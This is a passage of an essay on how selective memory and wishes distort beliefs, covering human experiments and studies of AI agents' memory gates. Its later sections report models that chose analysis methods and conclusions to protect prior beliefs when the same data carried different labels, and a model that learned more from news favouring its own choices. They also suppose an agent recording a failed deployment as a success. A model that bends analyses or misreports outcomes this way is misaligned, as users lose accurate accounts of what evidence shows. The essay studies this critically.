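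An agent can correct for its selective memory if it knows how often it keeps each kind of note. If it knows that the gate keeps 0.9 of successes and 0.3 of failures, it can divide the 63 remembered successes by 0.9 and the 9 remembered failures by 0.3 to recover the original 70 and 30. The number of missing notes is also evidence about the failure rate. The gate loses a tenth of successes and seven tenths of failures, so at a failure rate of 30 percent it should lose 7 + 21 = 28 notes out of 100, which matches the number missing.

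A partial correction can be worse than none. In an example from the same paper, an agent can do nothing, do a quick job, or do a careful job. Doing nothing has a payoff of 0. The quick job earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The careful job succeeds more often but lowers the payoff by 0.6 either way. The true success rates are 20 percent for the quick job and 40 percent for the careful one, so the average payoffs are −0.6 and −0.8, and the agent should do nothing. However, it remembers every success and only 3 percent of failures.

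A fully naive agent may settle on the quick job, because it thinks it is so able that extra care would be wasted. Another agent knows that it forgets failures but thinks it remembers 12 percent of them, so it corrects its estimated success rate only partway, to one half. At that level of ability extra care seems worthwhile, so it settles on the careful job, the worst of the three choices. It makes this error only if it works from its notes alone. If it also used a count of its jobs, it would see 20 successes in every 100 and get the rate right, since it knows that it never forgets a success.

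People behave much as this theory predicts. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each of 186 students a virtual urn of 100 balls that was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones. Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60 in 31.3 percent of cases, close to the correct third. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60 in 53.1 percent of cases, hardly better than the 56.6 percent among those who knew nothing of any selection. All three groups became more confident over the rounds. Yet many students in the last two groups saw almost only red balls, which would hardly ever happen in a fair draw from an urn with at most 60 red ones.

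Even people who know exactly how their information was selected don't always correct for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw mostly numbers that agreed with their guess. Everyone knew the selection rule and had passed a test on it, but many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. Most of those with a consistent method either corrected for the hidden numbers perfectly or ignored them completely. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half, so for many people the problem was more that they didn't think of those numbers than that they couldn't do the arithmetic.

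The closest evidence for language models comes from a comparison within Nakayashiki's experiment. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so the model could tell that a single failure meant little. The lesson still raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points in those worlds, compared with 18 in the others.

To correct its estimates, an agent needs to know how likely its gate is to keep a success and how likely it is to keep a failure. López-Pérez's students could make the correction because their rule consisted of those two numbers. Many real gates instead use a language model to score each note for usefulness or importance, and no one has worked out what those scores imply for the two probabilities. An agent can therefore know its gate's full instructions and still be unable to make the correction.

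## What experiments on people show about wishes, predictions and memory

A selective memory can mislead even an agent that reads its notes without any wishes of its own. People may also go wrong more directly, by expecting an outcome because they want it. Surveys fit this idea. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reports that before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But a voter may get both a preference and a forecast from the same newspaper, or may come to prefer a candidate who seems likely to win. Experimenters therefore choose which outcome each person will want, as with the two copies of the shop's agent.

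### Predictions when the odds are known

In a 1951 experiment, Marks had children draw from packs in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the cards had pictures. The children knew the percentage in each pack. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture. When only 10 percent of the cards had pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with students in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. Across all the packs, 61 percent expected a marked card when it would win points and 48 percent when it would lose them.

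Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments of this kind that they could find, including only those in which the researchers varied how desirable the outcome was and the participants had no control over it. For yes-or-no predictions, they measured the effect with an odds ratio, where 1 means that the wish made no difference. The odds that Irwin's students would predict the marked card were 61 to 39 when they wanted it and 48 to 52 when they didn't, and dividing the first odds by the second gives about 1.7. For stated probabilities, they used g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

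| Setting | What people gave | Samples | People | Average effect of the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 |
| Contests, markets and other natural settings | probability | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 |

An average odds ratio of 2.26 means that people who predict an unwanted card half of the time would predict a wanted one about 69 percent of the time. This average leaves out the children in Marks's study, whose ratio of 15.9 was far above all the others. Studies that paid or urged people to be accurate found almost the same ratio (2.09) as studies that did neither (2.31), though there were too few studies to rule out a difference.

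The effect disappeared when people had to state a probability. This may be partly because anyone who knows that half of the cards are marked can answer "50 percent". Still, a person who puts the chance at 50 percent and then names the card they would like to see has no false belief about the odds.

The small average for natural settings combines widely differing results. In two experiments, Price assigned people to arbitrary teams for a darts game, and they were clearly too hopeful about their own side (g of 1.30 and 0.67). In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too hopeful about a teammate's chances on easy topics, such as fast food chains, and too gloomy about hard ones, such as baroque music, and the overall effect was slightly negative.

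A study by Klein hints that wishes may bias probability estimates by changing how people interpret evidence. Participants would win $15 if a particular contestant beat another in ten rounds of estimating numbers of dots. Those who knew nothing about the contest showed no bias. Others first learned that the contestant they were judging had won the opening round, and they gave that win more weight when they wanted that contestant to win.

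### Guesses, prominence and strong hopes

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, attribute the gap between predictions and probabilities to what they call biased guessing. In their account, people judge the chances realistically, but when a prediction feels arbitrary, they guess the outcome they would like. To test this, the researchers first repeated the card experiment with 15 students. A computer showed the students what each card was worth, so the experimenter didn't know which card they wanted and couldn't hint at an answer. Students predicted a type of card 69 percent of the time when it would earn them a dollar, 50 percent when it was worth nothing and 38 percent when it would cost them a dollar. They had a reason to ignore their wishes, because each correct prediction earned 25 cents.

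Another 39 students answered trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. One answer to each question would earn or cost them a dollar if it was true, whichever answer they chose. The wish made little difference on questions like this one, which most people have at least a vague idea about. Students chose that answer 58 percent of the time when its truth would earn them a dollar and 52 percent when it would cost them one. The researchers then added questions that hardly anyone would know anything about, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. On those, the rates were 48 and 31 percent. Wishes seem to influence people's answers more when they know little about the question.

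In a direct comparison, some students named the card they expected and others moved a slider between certainty of one card and certainty of the other. Those who named a card chose the profitable one 72 percent of the time and the costly one 38 percent. On the slider, the averages were 53 percent for the profitable card and 48 percent for the costly one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Another 44 students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a hunch for each draw, and only the hunches favoured the profitable card. These experiments are small, and the slider result doesn't rule out a slight effect on belief, but they are a good reason not to treat a hopeful yes-or-no prediction as proof of a motivated belief.

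Even a biased probability may have a cause other than desire. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match. Those people rated the team's chances higher than people who would profit from its opponent's victory. When the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, people again rated that team's chances higher. The researchers concluded that prominence alone might explain the first result. The same problem could arise in a test on an AI agent, because a profile that praises a deployment tool also makes the tool prominent. Such a test would need another copy of the agent whose profile mentions the tool without favouring it.

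Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, doubt that a few dollars can create the kind of wish people have about their health or marriage, so they studied fans of American football instead. The fans predicted the winner and margin of each game in every week of the 17-week 2008 season. The main analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and each week's best forecaster received a $50 gift card.

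In every week, fans picked their favourite team to win at least 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for other teams. On average, the favourites won exactly half of their games. After four months of results, the bias was as strong as it had been after four weeks. The fans did learn something, because their picks for their favourite's games correlated better with the results as the season went on. They got better at telling which games their team would win while still expecting it to win too many. (Their predicted margins showed the same lasting optimism but no such improvement.)

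Researchers can't randomly assign people a favourite team, so Massey and colleagues had to rule out other explanations statistically. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team to win if it was their favourite. The difference was still 16 points after adjusting for the bookmakers' forecast, the actual result, the team's record, the fan's familiarity with it and home advantage. Half of the fans also rated each week how badly they wanted a win, and their optimism rose and fell with that rating.

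The bias was greatest in even games. When the bookmakers' forecast implied a 50 percent chance, fans picked their own team about 70 percent of the time. Biased guessing would produce this pattern even if fans didn't believe their team had a 70 percent chance in each even game. Fans may also have picked their team out of loyalty, but Massey and colleagues find this unlikely, because the loyalty would have to extend to teams that a fan merely liked, vary from week to week and disappear when a win or a loss was nearly certain. They admit that raising the rewards for accuracy wouldn't settle the matter. If the bias persisted, the rewards might still have been too small, and if it shrank, some fans might have been betting against their team to make a defeat less disappointing.

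Later experiments support the bias but leave its cause open. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran six studies of events that depend partly on chance and partly on things a person could know. In the first, 53 students predicted races between pairs of toy cars and had a reason to want either the blue or the yellow team to win. This preference affected their predictions more when the two cars looked equally fast, as biased guessing implies. The researchers also expected a stronger bias on tracks with bumps and obstacles, where a slow car can win by luck, but they didn't find one over the six studies as a whole.

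The order in which people consider their wishes and the facts may matter too. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, showed 708 baseball fans the facts about eight games, one of which involved their favourite team. Some fans first said whom they wanted to win, and others first said who they thought would win. Halfway through, some also did a puzzle meant to make them want their beliefs to be more consistent. After that puzzle, fans who stated their preference first made more biased predictions, while those who predicted first stayed closer to the facts. Russo and Corbin also cite work in which the bias persisted despite a $50 reward for accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that people merely say what they like when little is at stake.

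### Bad news that fades

In all of these experiments, people forecast something still unknown, but a wish can also affect what people later remember of something they were told. The clearest evidence comes from *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020). Participants solved ten puzzles of a type often used to measure intelligence. Zimmermann then matched each of them with nine people who had taken the same test earlier, and asked for the probability that they ranked in the top half of this group of ten. Next, he told them whether they ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of the group. Some participants gave a new estimate the same day and others a month later, and all earned more for accurate estimates.

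The experiment is convincing because the three members are chosen at random. Someone who ranks fifth out of ten is ahead of five of the other nine, and has about a 12 percent chance of hearing that they beat all three and about a 5 percent chance of hearing that they beat none. People with the same rank therefore get different news, so a difference between those who heard good news and those who heard bad can't be due to their ability, or to able people having better memories.

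On the day of the feedback, good news raised people's estimates and bad news lowered them, and Zimmermann found little sign that they gave the good news more weight. A month later, the effect of good news remained, but confidence after bad news had returned to about its earlier level. Zimmermann asked other participants to recall the feedback after a month. They recalled bad news less accurately than good news, although they were paid for accuracy.

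A calculation with invented figures shows how this inflates beliefs. Suppose everyone starts at 50 percent, good news moves a person to 60, bad news moves a person to 40, and half the people hear each kind. The average stays at 50. If the bad news then fades and the good news doesn't, half the people are at 60 and half are back at 50, so the average rises to 55.

Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2024) found a similar pattern among investors. According to Amelio and Zimmermann's (2023) review, *Motivated Memory in Economics*, participants first divided some money between a stock and a safe bond. The stock was either good or bad, and a good one was more likely to make gains. Participants then saw a series of returns. Either immediately or a week later, they recalled those returns, estimated the chance that the stock was good and decided whether to invest again. People who had chosen the stock remembered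 too many gains and too few losses, were too optimistic about the stock and put too much money back into it. The more their memories favoured the gains, the more likely they were to make the wrong choice.

Both groups had watched the same kind of returns under the same conditions, so a difference between them suggests a difference in memory rather than in how closely people paid attention. Of the human experiments, this one most resembles the shop agent's problem with its supplier. In both cases, someone has made a choice, seen both good and bad results, and must decide from memory whether to make that choice again.

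### Invented successes and flattering ranks

People can also remember successes that never happened. Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020), in *Motivated False Memory*, gave people an intelligence test. Several months later, they showed each person six questions with the correct answers, only four of which had been on the test. For each question, people could say that they had answered it correctly, had answered it incorrectly, had never seen it or didn't remember.

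This design separates three flattering errors. Someone may forget a wrong answer (positive amnesia), remember a wrong answer as a right one (positive confabulation), or remember correctly answering a question that was never on the test (positive delusion). All three were more common than the corresponding unflattering errors, and Amelio and Zimmermann put their rates at between 25 and 50 percent. People who gave more weight to immediate rewards were more prone to confabulation and delusion, but not to amnesia.

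Sensible guessing could explain part of this result. A person who usually solves such puzzles, but has forgotten a particular one, might reasonably assume they got it right. Chew and colleagues did not assign good and bad results at random, so their experiment can't rule this out as cleanly as Zimmermann's can. False memories still matter for the comparison with AI agents, because a gate that only keeps or drops records can't produce them. In an AI agent, a similar error would have to come from the model that writes or rewrites the notes, for example if it recorded a failed deployment as a success.

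In a field study, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) looked at store managers who regularly learned how their performance ranked. According to Amelio and Zimmermann, the managers predicted which fifth of the ranking they would be in next quarter and recalled which fifth they had been in before. They were overconfident on the whole and stayed that way despite the feedback. Managers who had done well remembered their rank accurately. Those who had ranked lower made more errors, and these tended to make their rank better than it had been.

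Some of that flattery is a matter of arithmetic, because a manager in the bottom fifth can only misremember upwards. But managers in the top fifth can only misremember downwards, and few did, so the bottom managers must have made more errors for some other reason. They may have wished to forget, or people with poor memories may make poor managers, and a field study of this kind can't easily separate the two explanations.

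Other field studies link memory more closely to belief. Roy-Chowdhury (2022) found that teenage students tended to remember better mathematics grades than they had received, and that their later self-confidence depended on the grades they remembered, not on their actual grades. Sial and colleagues (2023) compared the memories of 1,292 gym members with attendance records. Members with more biased memories also made larger overestimates of how often they would go in the coming weeks.

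People can also misremember in ways that protect their view of their own morals. In experiments by Carlson and colleagues (2020), people divided money between themselves and a stranger and later recalled how much they had given. Only those who had given less than they themselves considered fair remembered being more generous than they were, and this error faded when a computer imposed the division. The error depended on whether people had met their own standard and whether they were responsible for the act, so they were filtering their memories by something like the moral profiles that some AI agents have.

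People may have a practical reason to forget that they cheated. Galeotti and colleagues (2020) let people cheat in a game by misreporting their winnings, and tested their memories three weeks later. Just before the test, they told some of them that they could give back part of the money, and should do so if they had cheated. Cheaters who were told this misremembered their reports more than people who had had no chance to cheat. Cheaters who weren't told showed no such effect, which suggests that the others forgot more to justify keeping the money than to feel good about themselves.

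### When people remember anyway

Under some conditions, people stop remembering good news better than bad. When Zimmermann told people in advance that he would ask for their estimates again in a month and pay for accuracy, bad news had a much more lasting effect. A large enough reward for correct recall also improved people's memory of the bad news, even when the question came as a surprise. Money couldn't have brought back a memory they had lost, so they must have been suppressing it. Gödker and colleagues likewise found that the bias disappeared on average when they greatly increased the reward for accurate recall.

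These limits affect how much we can learn from the experiments about ordinary life, because most of the researchers didn't warn participants that their memories would be tested. An investor who looks up an account statement before every decision may behave more like the participants who expected a test, while a manager who has no reason to check last year's ranking may behave more like those who didn't.

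Of the 11 empirical papers that Amelio and Zimmermann compare, only Zimmermann's experiment and the one on investors establish by design that the content of the news caused the difference in memory. Amelio and Zimmermann also point out that each study jointly tests the assumptions that people want to hold a certain belief and that they use memory to protect it. If a study finds no effect, either assumption could be false.

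Not every experiment finds that people protect themselves from bad news. Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, in *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, gave men and women feedback on their verbal and mathematical skills and followed them for a week. Differences between the sexes in confidence and willingness to compete persisted, particularly among people who had received bad news, but motivated reasoning did not explain the results well. Amelio and Zimmermann, who cite an earlier version of this work, think the bias may have been absent because participants expected a later test.

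Results are even more mixed in experiments on how people react to news as they receive it. Amelio and Zimmermann list several in which people gave good news about themselves more weight than bad, one in which they gave bad news more weight, and one about financial decisions that found no significant difference. Kozakiewicz compared people who received real news with people who considered the same news hypothetically, and found that those who received real news responded very differently to good and bad news. Zimmermann, as mentioned, found little asymmetry on the first day.

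People can also influence what evidence they receive, before memory is involved. Castagnetti and Schmacker let participants choose the kind of feedback they would get about either their rank in an intelligence test or a random number. Accurate beliefs earned money in both cases, but participants were less likely to choose the most informative feedback when it was about their intelligence. Many preferred feedback that made bad news less noticeable.

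### Visible odds and kept evidence

Taken at face value, these experiments suggest that wishes affect how people judge odds they can see much less than which evidence they remember. A wish hardly changed the probability people stated when they knew how many cards were marked, but it changed both what they remembered and what they believed when they had to rely on month-old feedback or week-old returns.

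The comparison isn't quite fair, because the wishes differed as well as the tasks. In the card experiments, people wanted to win a dollar. In the memory experiments, they wanted to be intelligent or to have invested well, which most people value more than a dollar. The football fans also had strong wishes, and they were biased about games even though professional forecasts and full results were public. Stronger wishes might therefore explain part of the difference between the two sets of experiments. A better test would give people the same wish and the same evidence, and vary only whether they could still see a complete tally when they made their estimates.

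Zimmermann's experiment comes close to this. Everyone took the same intelligence test and received the same type of feedback, and chance determined who got good news. People treated good and bad news almost alike right after the feedback, but not a month later. The experiment on investors also compares immediate with delayed recall. Both results make it more likely that the delay itself allows wishes to influence beliefs. But the immediate effect in Kozakiewicz's experiment and the persistent optimism of the football fans make it hard to believe that wishes influence beliefs only through memory.

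Yes-or-no predictions may cause problems even if people's probabilities are sound. A person who thinks two suppliers are equally reliable, but always guesses in favour of the one they like, will learn little about the other.

### From human forgetting to a write gate

An AI agent with an outcome-dependent write gate may be worse off than Zimmermann's participants, who still had some trace of the bad news and could recover it when enough money was at stake. The agent can't recover a note that the gate dropped, however high the stakes. Filters that act at retrieval, such as the salience step in PsychoAgent, are closer to human suppression.

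What people forget also depends on what they expect to need. They remembered bad news better when they knew that someone would ask them about it and pay them for accuracy. A gate accounts for future questions only if its rule includes them. If it scores notes by how well they fit a profile, it will give a note about Thursday's outage the same score whether or not the owner plans to review the deployment tool next month.

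We can infer little from the human results about how large the distortion would be in an AI agent. People's retention rates depend on their motives, the delay and the reward, while a gate's rates depend on its rule, the model that applies the rule and any later deletion. A gate that keeps every success and drops every failure would be far more selective than any of the people in these studies. In another gate, the value criterion might hardly matter because other criteria outweigh it.

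An agent without wishes would avoid desirability bias, but not the effects of its gate. The teenagers' self-confidence depended on the grades they remembered. A stranger who didn't care how the students had done would also have thought too highly of them if he had only those remembered grades and took them as accurate. Only tests on models can settle whether a language model reads without wishes.

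Unlike a naive reader, people can treat a missing memory as a sign of bad news. In an economic model by Bénabou and Tirole (2002), which inspired many of the memory experiments, a person has a reason to forget bad news about their own ability, because confidence will make them work harder later, when the temptation to slack off is strong. But the person later knows they had this reason to forget, so if they remember no feedback, they suspect it was bad and become less confident.

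An explicit gate also makes the question much easier to study. Zimmermann couldn't switch off his participants' forgetting, so he compared different people at different delays and inferred what had happened in between. With an AI agent, a researcher can save every candidate record, run copies of the agent through the same events with different gates, and give each copy the complete record to see whether its beliefs change.

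## What experiments on AI agents show

Researchers have so far run only parts of the experiment just described. Some have filtered agents' memories by whether past attempts succeeded, then counted how many new tasks the agents solved. Others have looked for signs that models favour particular conclusions, without changing what the models remember. Still others have put a user's preference in memory to see whether it displaces a fact.

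### Lessons from successes and failures

Many agents store lessons as well as raw records. After each task, a language model reads the log of what the agent did and what happened, then writes short advice for next time. A filter that keeps only advice from successful attempts selects by outcome, much like one that favours good news.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate in two text-based simulations. In PlanCraft the agent crafts Minecraft items, and in ScienceWorld it does simple science experiments. The agent scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and highest with both.

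An average score can hide damage, because a memory may help with some tasks and spoil others. Lee and colleagues therefore ran each task three times without memory, took the majority result, and calculated two rates:

Gain = P(success with memory | failure without memory)

Regression = P(failure with memory | success without memory)

Regression was highest when the agent saw only lessons from failures, without the logs behind them, at 9.3 percent in PlanCraft and 9.4 percent in ScienceWorld. In WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, each lesson links to its log, which the agent can open when the lesson looks doubtful. With those links, the rates fell to 7.1 and 8.9 percent.

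Agents sometimes fail tasks they solved before just by chance. Averaged over all eight of the study's test sets, an agent that tried again without memory failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had already solved. So although agents failed more previously solved tasks with lessons from failures than with other lessons, the number may be no higher than chance would produce.

Failures are hard to learn from because the model that writes the lesson is told only that the attempt failed, and has to guess which action caused the failure. In one PlanCraft case, it blamed a procedure that works. An agent that had only the lessons followed this lesson and failed, although another lesson in its memory recommended the procedure. An agent with the logs looked up a successful attempt, saw that the procedure worked and solved the task. A gate that dropped all failures would have prevented this mistake, but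 the agent did worse overall without them.

Lee and colleagues scored the agent's performance on tasks but didn't ask it how often a procedure works. They also fixed the memory before testing began, so a gap in it couldn't affect what the agent experienced and recorded next. Their result gives reason to expect that a memory filter that favors good news would make an agent somewhat less competent, but it doesn't measure how far the agent's beliefs would drift.

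In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent did about as well with lessons from successes as with lessons from failures. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and handled four sequences of 200 requests. Each request required several tools, which the agent had to find among hundreds.

| Lessons in memory | Needed tools found | Tool calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
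|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| from failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| from successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| from both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

All three memories improved the final answers, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. With lessons from failures, the agent kept looking for parts of the request it hadn't dealt with, while with lessons from successes it wasted fewer calls. For example, one user wanted a fact about the number 42, some links on diversity and inclusion, and an example of how to use the word "excellent". Without memory, the agent ran one broad search, found only a dictionary tool and made up plausible links. With both kinds of lesson, it searched separately for each part and found a tool for each.

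The agent in the last row of the table had an advantage over the others because it kept both kinds of lesson. Each kind had room for ten entries, so it could hold twenty. The model that wrote the lessons also looked for good and bad steps within each attempt, so a memory of "successes" could include a good step from an attempt that failed overall. Keeping only "successes" in this way filters out much less than dropping every failed attempt.

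The form of a memory also affects whether failures help. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested agents on shopping tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Their method, which writes general strategies and warnings, solved 46.5 percent of the tasks using successes alone and 49.7 percent when they added failures. An agent with no memory solved 39.0 percent. The test had fewer than 200 tasks, so adding failures gained about six.

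When Ouyang and colleagues added failed attempts to an older method that turns past attempts into step-by-step workflows, its success rate fell from 44.4 to 42.2 percent. They explain that the method was built only for successes. A workflow taken from a failed attempt probably reads like any other set of instructions, and an agent that follows it will fail in the same way.

The ReasoningBank agent had no true labels, so a model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and it was right 72.7 percent of the time. ReasoningBank also tested simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 percent, and the agent solved about as many tasks with each. Advice such as "check the order number twice" can be useful whether or not the attempt behind it succeeded. Wrong labels would do more harm to an estimate of reliability, as they did in the example of the shop's supplier, because a failure rate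 is calculated from the labels.

### Examples to copy and evidence about the world

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for keeping only successes. It studied agents that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path or recognised attacks on a network. Each agent stored past tasks with its own outputs, and later retrieved the records most similar to a new task as examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right under four gates.

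| Job | Add nothing to the starting memory | Add everything | Add what a language model approves | Add only correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

Strict selection worked best in all three jobs, and adding everything to memory was worse than adding nothing. This happens because of what Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output closely resembles the stored output, including its mistakes. If the agent stores its new output, the mistake spreads to later tasks.

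This is compatible with the case for keeping failures, because agents use stored examples and records of evidence for different purposes. An agent uses a stored example to decide what to do in a similar situation. If it is going to copy the example, the example should be a good one, and the agent loses little by never seeing bad ones. An agent uses records as evidence to estimate what usually happens, and for that it needs a fair sample of both good and bad outcomes.

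An agent can use the same file for examples to follow and for evidence, but a file saved as examples can mislead when used as evidence. If the shop's agent saves the exact commands from successful deployments only, they are a good template for the next one. But the agent shouldn't rely on them when the owner asks how risky it would be to deploy on a busy evening, because they leave out the failures.

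Storing only successes can lead an agent to copy the wrong example. If the shop's old deployment script worked on 50 of 100 runs and its new one worked on nine of ten, the agent's memory will hold 50 examples of the old script and nine of the new. An agent that copies whatever it finds most often will keep using the script that fails half the time.

In the strict condition of this study, the researchers compared each output with the known right answer, so the gate selected for correctness rather than fit with a value. A gate that kept outputs because they suited a profile would pass some mistakes, and experience-following would then spread them. The quality of the test also matters, since the driving agent did worse when a language model decided what to keep than if it had added nothing to memory.

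Errors can spread through an agent's logs as well as by copying. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop that starts when an agent follows a faulty rule. The log of that task records what the agent did, and a model that later reads the log writes the same faulty rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the loop, because the log remains. The paper's evidence is that faulty rules tended to appear after earlier faulty rules, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

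Wang and colleagues compared memories that kept logs, rules or both, using three models on three sets of tasks. Keeping only logs beat keeping only rules in seven of the nine combinations. Adding rules to the logs sometimes lowered success. With Llama-4-Scout, it cut success in ScienceWorld from 20.0 to 7.2 percent, below the 9.4 percent achieved by a basic agent without memory. The best design in eight of the nine combinations kept the logs, wrote fresh advice for each task and then discarded it.

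None of these rules came from a value filter. But if a model's preferences influenced the wording of a stored rule, the same loop could carry that influence into later rules, even after someone removed the original rule.

### The same data under different labels

The experiments on memory measure competence, so they don't show whether language models lean towards favoured conclusions when they can see all the evidence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested this by giving agents the same numbers under different labels. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and could write code and analyse the data as they liked. The main experiment had 1,800 runs.

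Before the experiment, Yang measured each agent's beliefs by asking it many times which of two claims was more likely. All four agents thought alcohol was more likely than COVID-19 vaccination to cause throat cancer. They also thought manipulation was more likely in Venezuela's 2024 election than in the American one, and gave Turkey a better chance of decisive success against Cyprus than China against Taiwan. A neutral version of each question used placeholders such as "exposure X" or "country X".

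In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were designed so that it did, and a sound analysis would find this. The records also included doctor's visits and medicines from after the exposure. Adjusting for these hides part of the harm, because the analysis then compares only people who later received similar medical care, and the exposure may have led to that care.

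Given the same numbers, GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in 100 percent of runs when it was labeled alcohol and 12 percent when it was labeled vaccination. The gap between the two labels was 88 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 84 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions didn't depend on the label.

The other two tasks gave weaker results in the same direction. In the election data, manipulation had shifted the margin between the candidates by about 0.9 percentage points, and the agents reported larger shifts when they believed the data came from Venezuela. Even GPT-5.6 Sol showed some effect here. In the military forecast, the true chance of success was 58 percent. The agents gave higher estimates for Turkey than for China, although GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answer again stayed almost the same.

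Different conclusions can be reasonable. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, and an analyst who knows this has good reason to use that knowledge when interpreting doubtful data. But someone who asks what one dataset shows may get an answer that depends mostly on what the agent already believed, with no way to tell this from the report.

To see whether the agents were also choosing their methods to suit their beliefs, Yang ran 600 more trials on data in which the exposure had no effect. In this data, adjusting for later visits and medicines makes the exposure look harmful. An agent that adjusts because of a fixed idea about vaccines and alcohol should treat each label the same way in both datasets, while an agent that is protecting its beliefs should adjust only when the result supports them. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent based its final answer on the misleading adjustment.

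| Agent | Real harm, "alcohol" | Real harm, "vaccination" | No effect, "alcohol" | No effect, "vaccination" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 switched sides as a belief-protecting agent would. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only in the data with real harm. In those data, it also kept working longer after an unwelcome result. After running the correct analysis, it issued an average of about 4.5 further commands when the label was vaccination and about one when it was alcohol.

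When the data contained no effect, Claude Opus 4.8 never relied on the misleading adjustment and reported almost the same average effect size under every label. Yet it concluded that alcohol was harmful in 24 percent of runs and that vaccination was harmful in none. This looks more like an analyst interpreting the same number in light of a strong prior. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive" and weaker in the election and military tasks.

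Yang uses "motivated reasoning" to mean a selective search that protects what an agent already believes, rather than a belief that depends on what the agent wants. Yang asked the agents which claims they thought were likely, but not which they wanted to be true, so the experiment measured the influence of prior beliefs, not desires. The vaccination task may involve both, because developers may train models to avoid spreading false alarms about vaccines, which could give a model something like a preference about the answer as well as a belief.

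No gate filtered the data in this experiment, and each run was a single session. Still, the results raise a problem for gates that use a language model to judge whether a record is credible. Even without a value criterion, a model that finds fault with unexpected results could be more likely to reject records that contradict its beliefs. This would bias the agent's memory toward what the model already assumed.

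Clearer instructions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which causal effect to estimate, the gap between alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 to 72 points. When the instructions also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure, the gap fell to 54 points.

### Do models learn more from good news?

An older experiment comes closer to desire, because its outcomes were wins and losses. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early model, play pairs of virtual slot machines. They then looked for the learning rule that best explained its choices. In this rule, V is the model's estimate of what a machine pays and r is the latest payment:

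new V = V + α⁺(r − V) if the payment was better than expected

new V = V + α⁻(r − V) if it was worse

An even-handed learner has equal values of α⁺ and α⁻. For Claude v1.3 the best fit was 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. Suppose a machine pays 1 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so it's worth 0.5 a play. Under this rule, the average estimate settles at

(0.5 × 0.87) / (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

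This is the same formula as for remembered frequencies, with learning rates in place of retention probabilities. A model that learned this way would overrate the machine as much as a naive reader would if its gate were almost nine times as likely to keep a win as a loss.

The asymmetry disappeared when someone else made the choices. When the model made them and was also shown what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. So the model learned more from news that supported its own choices, whether that news was good or bad. The shop's agent is in a similar position, because it recommended the deployment tool itself.

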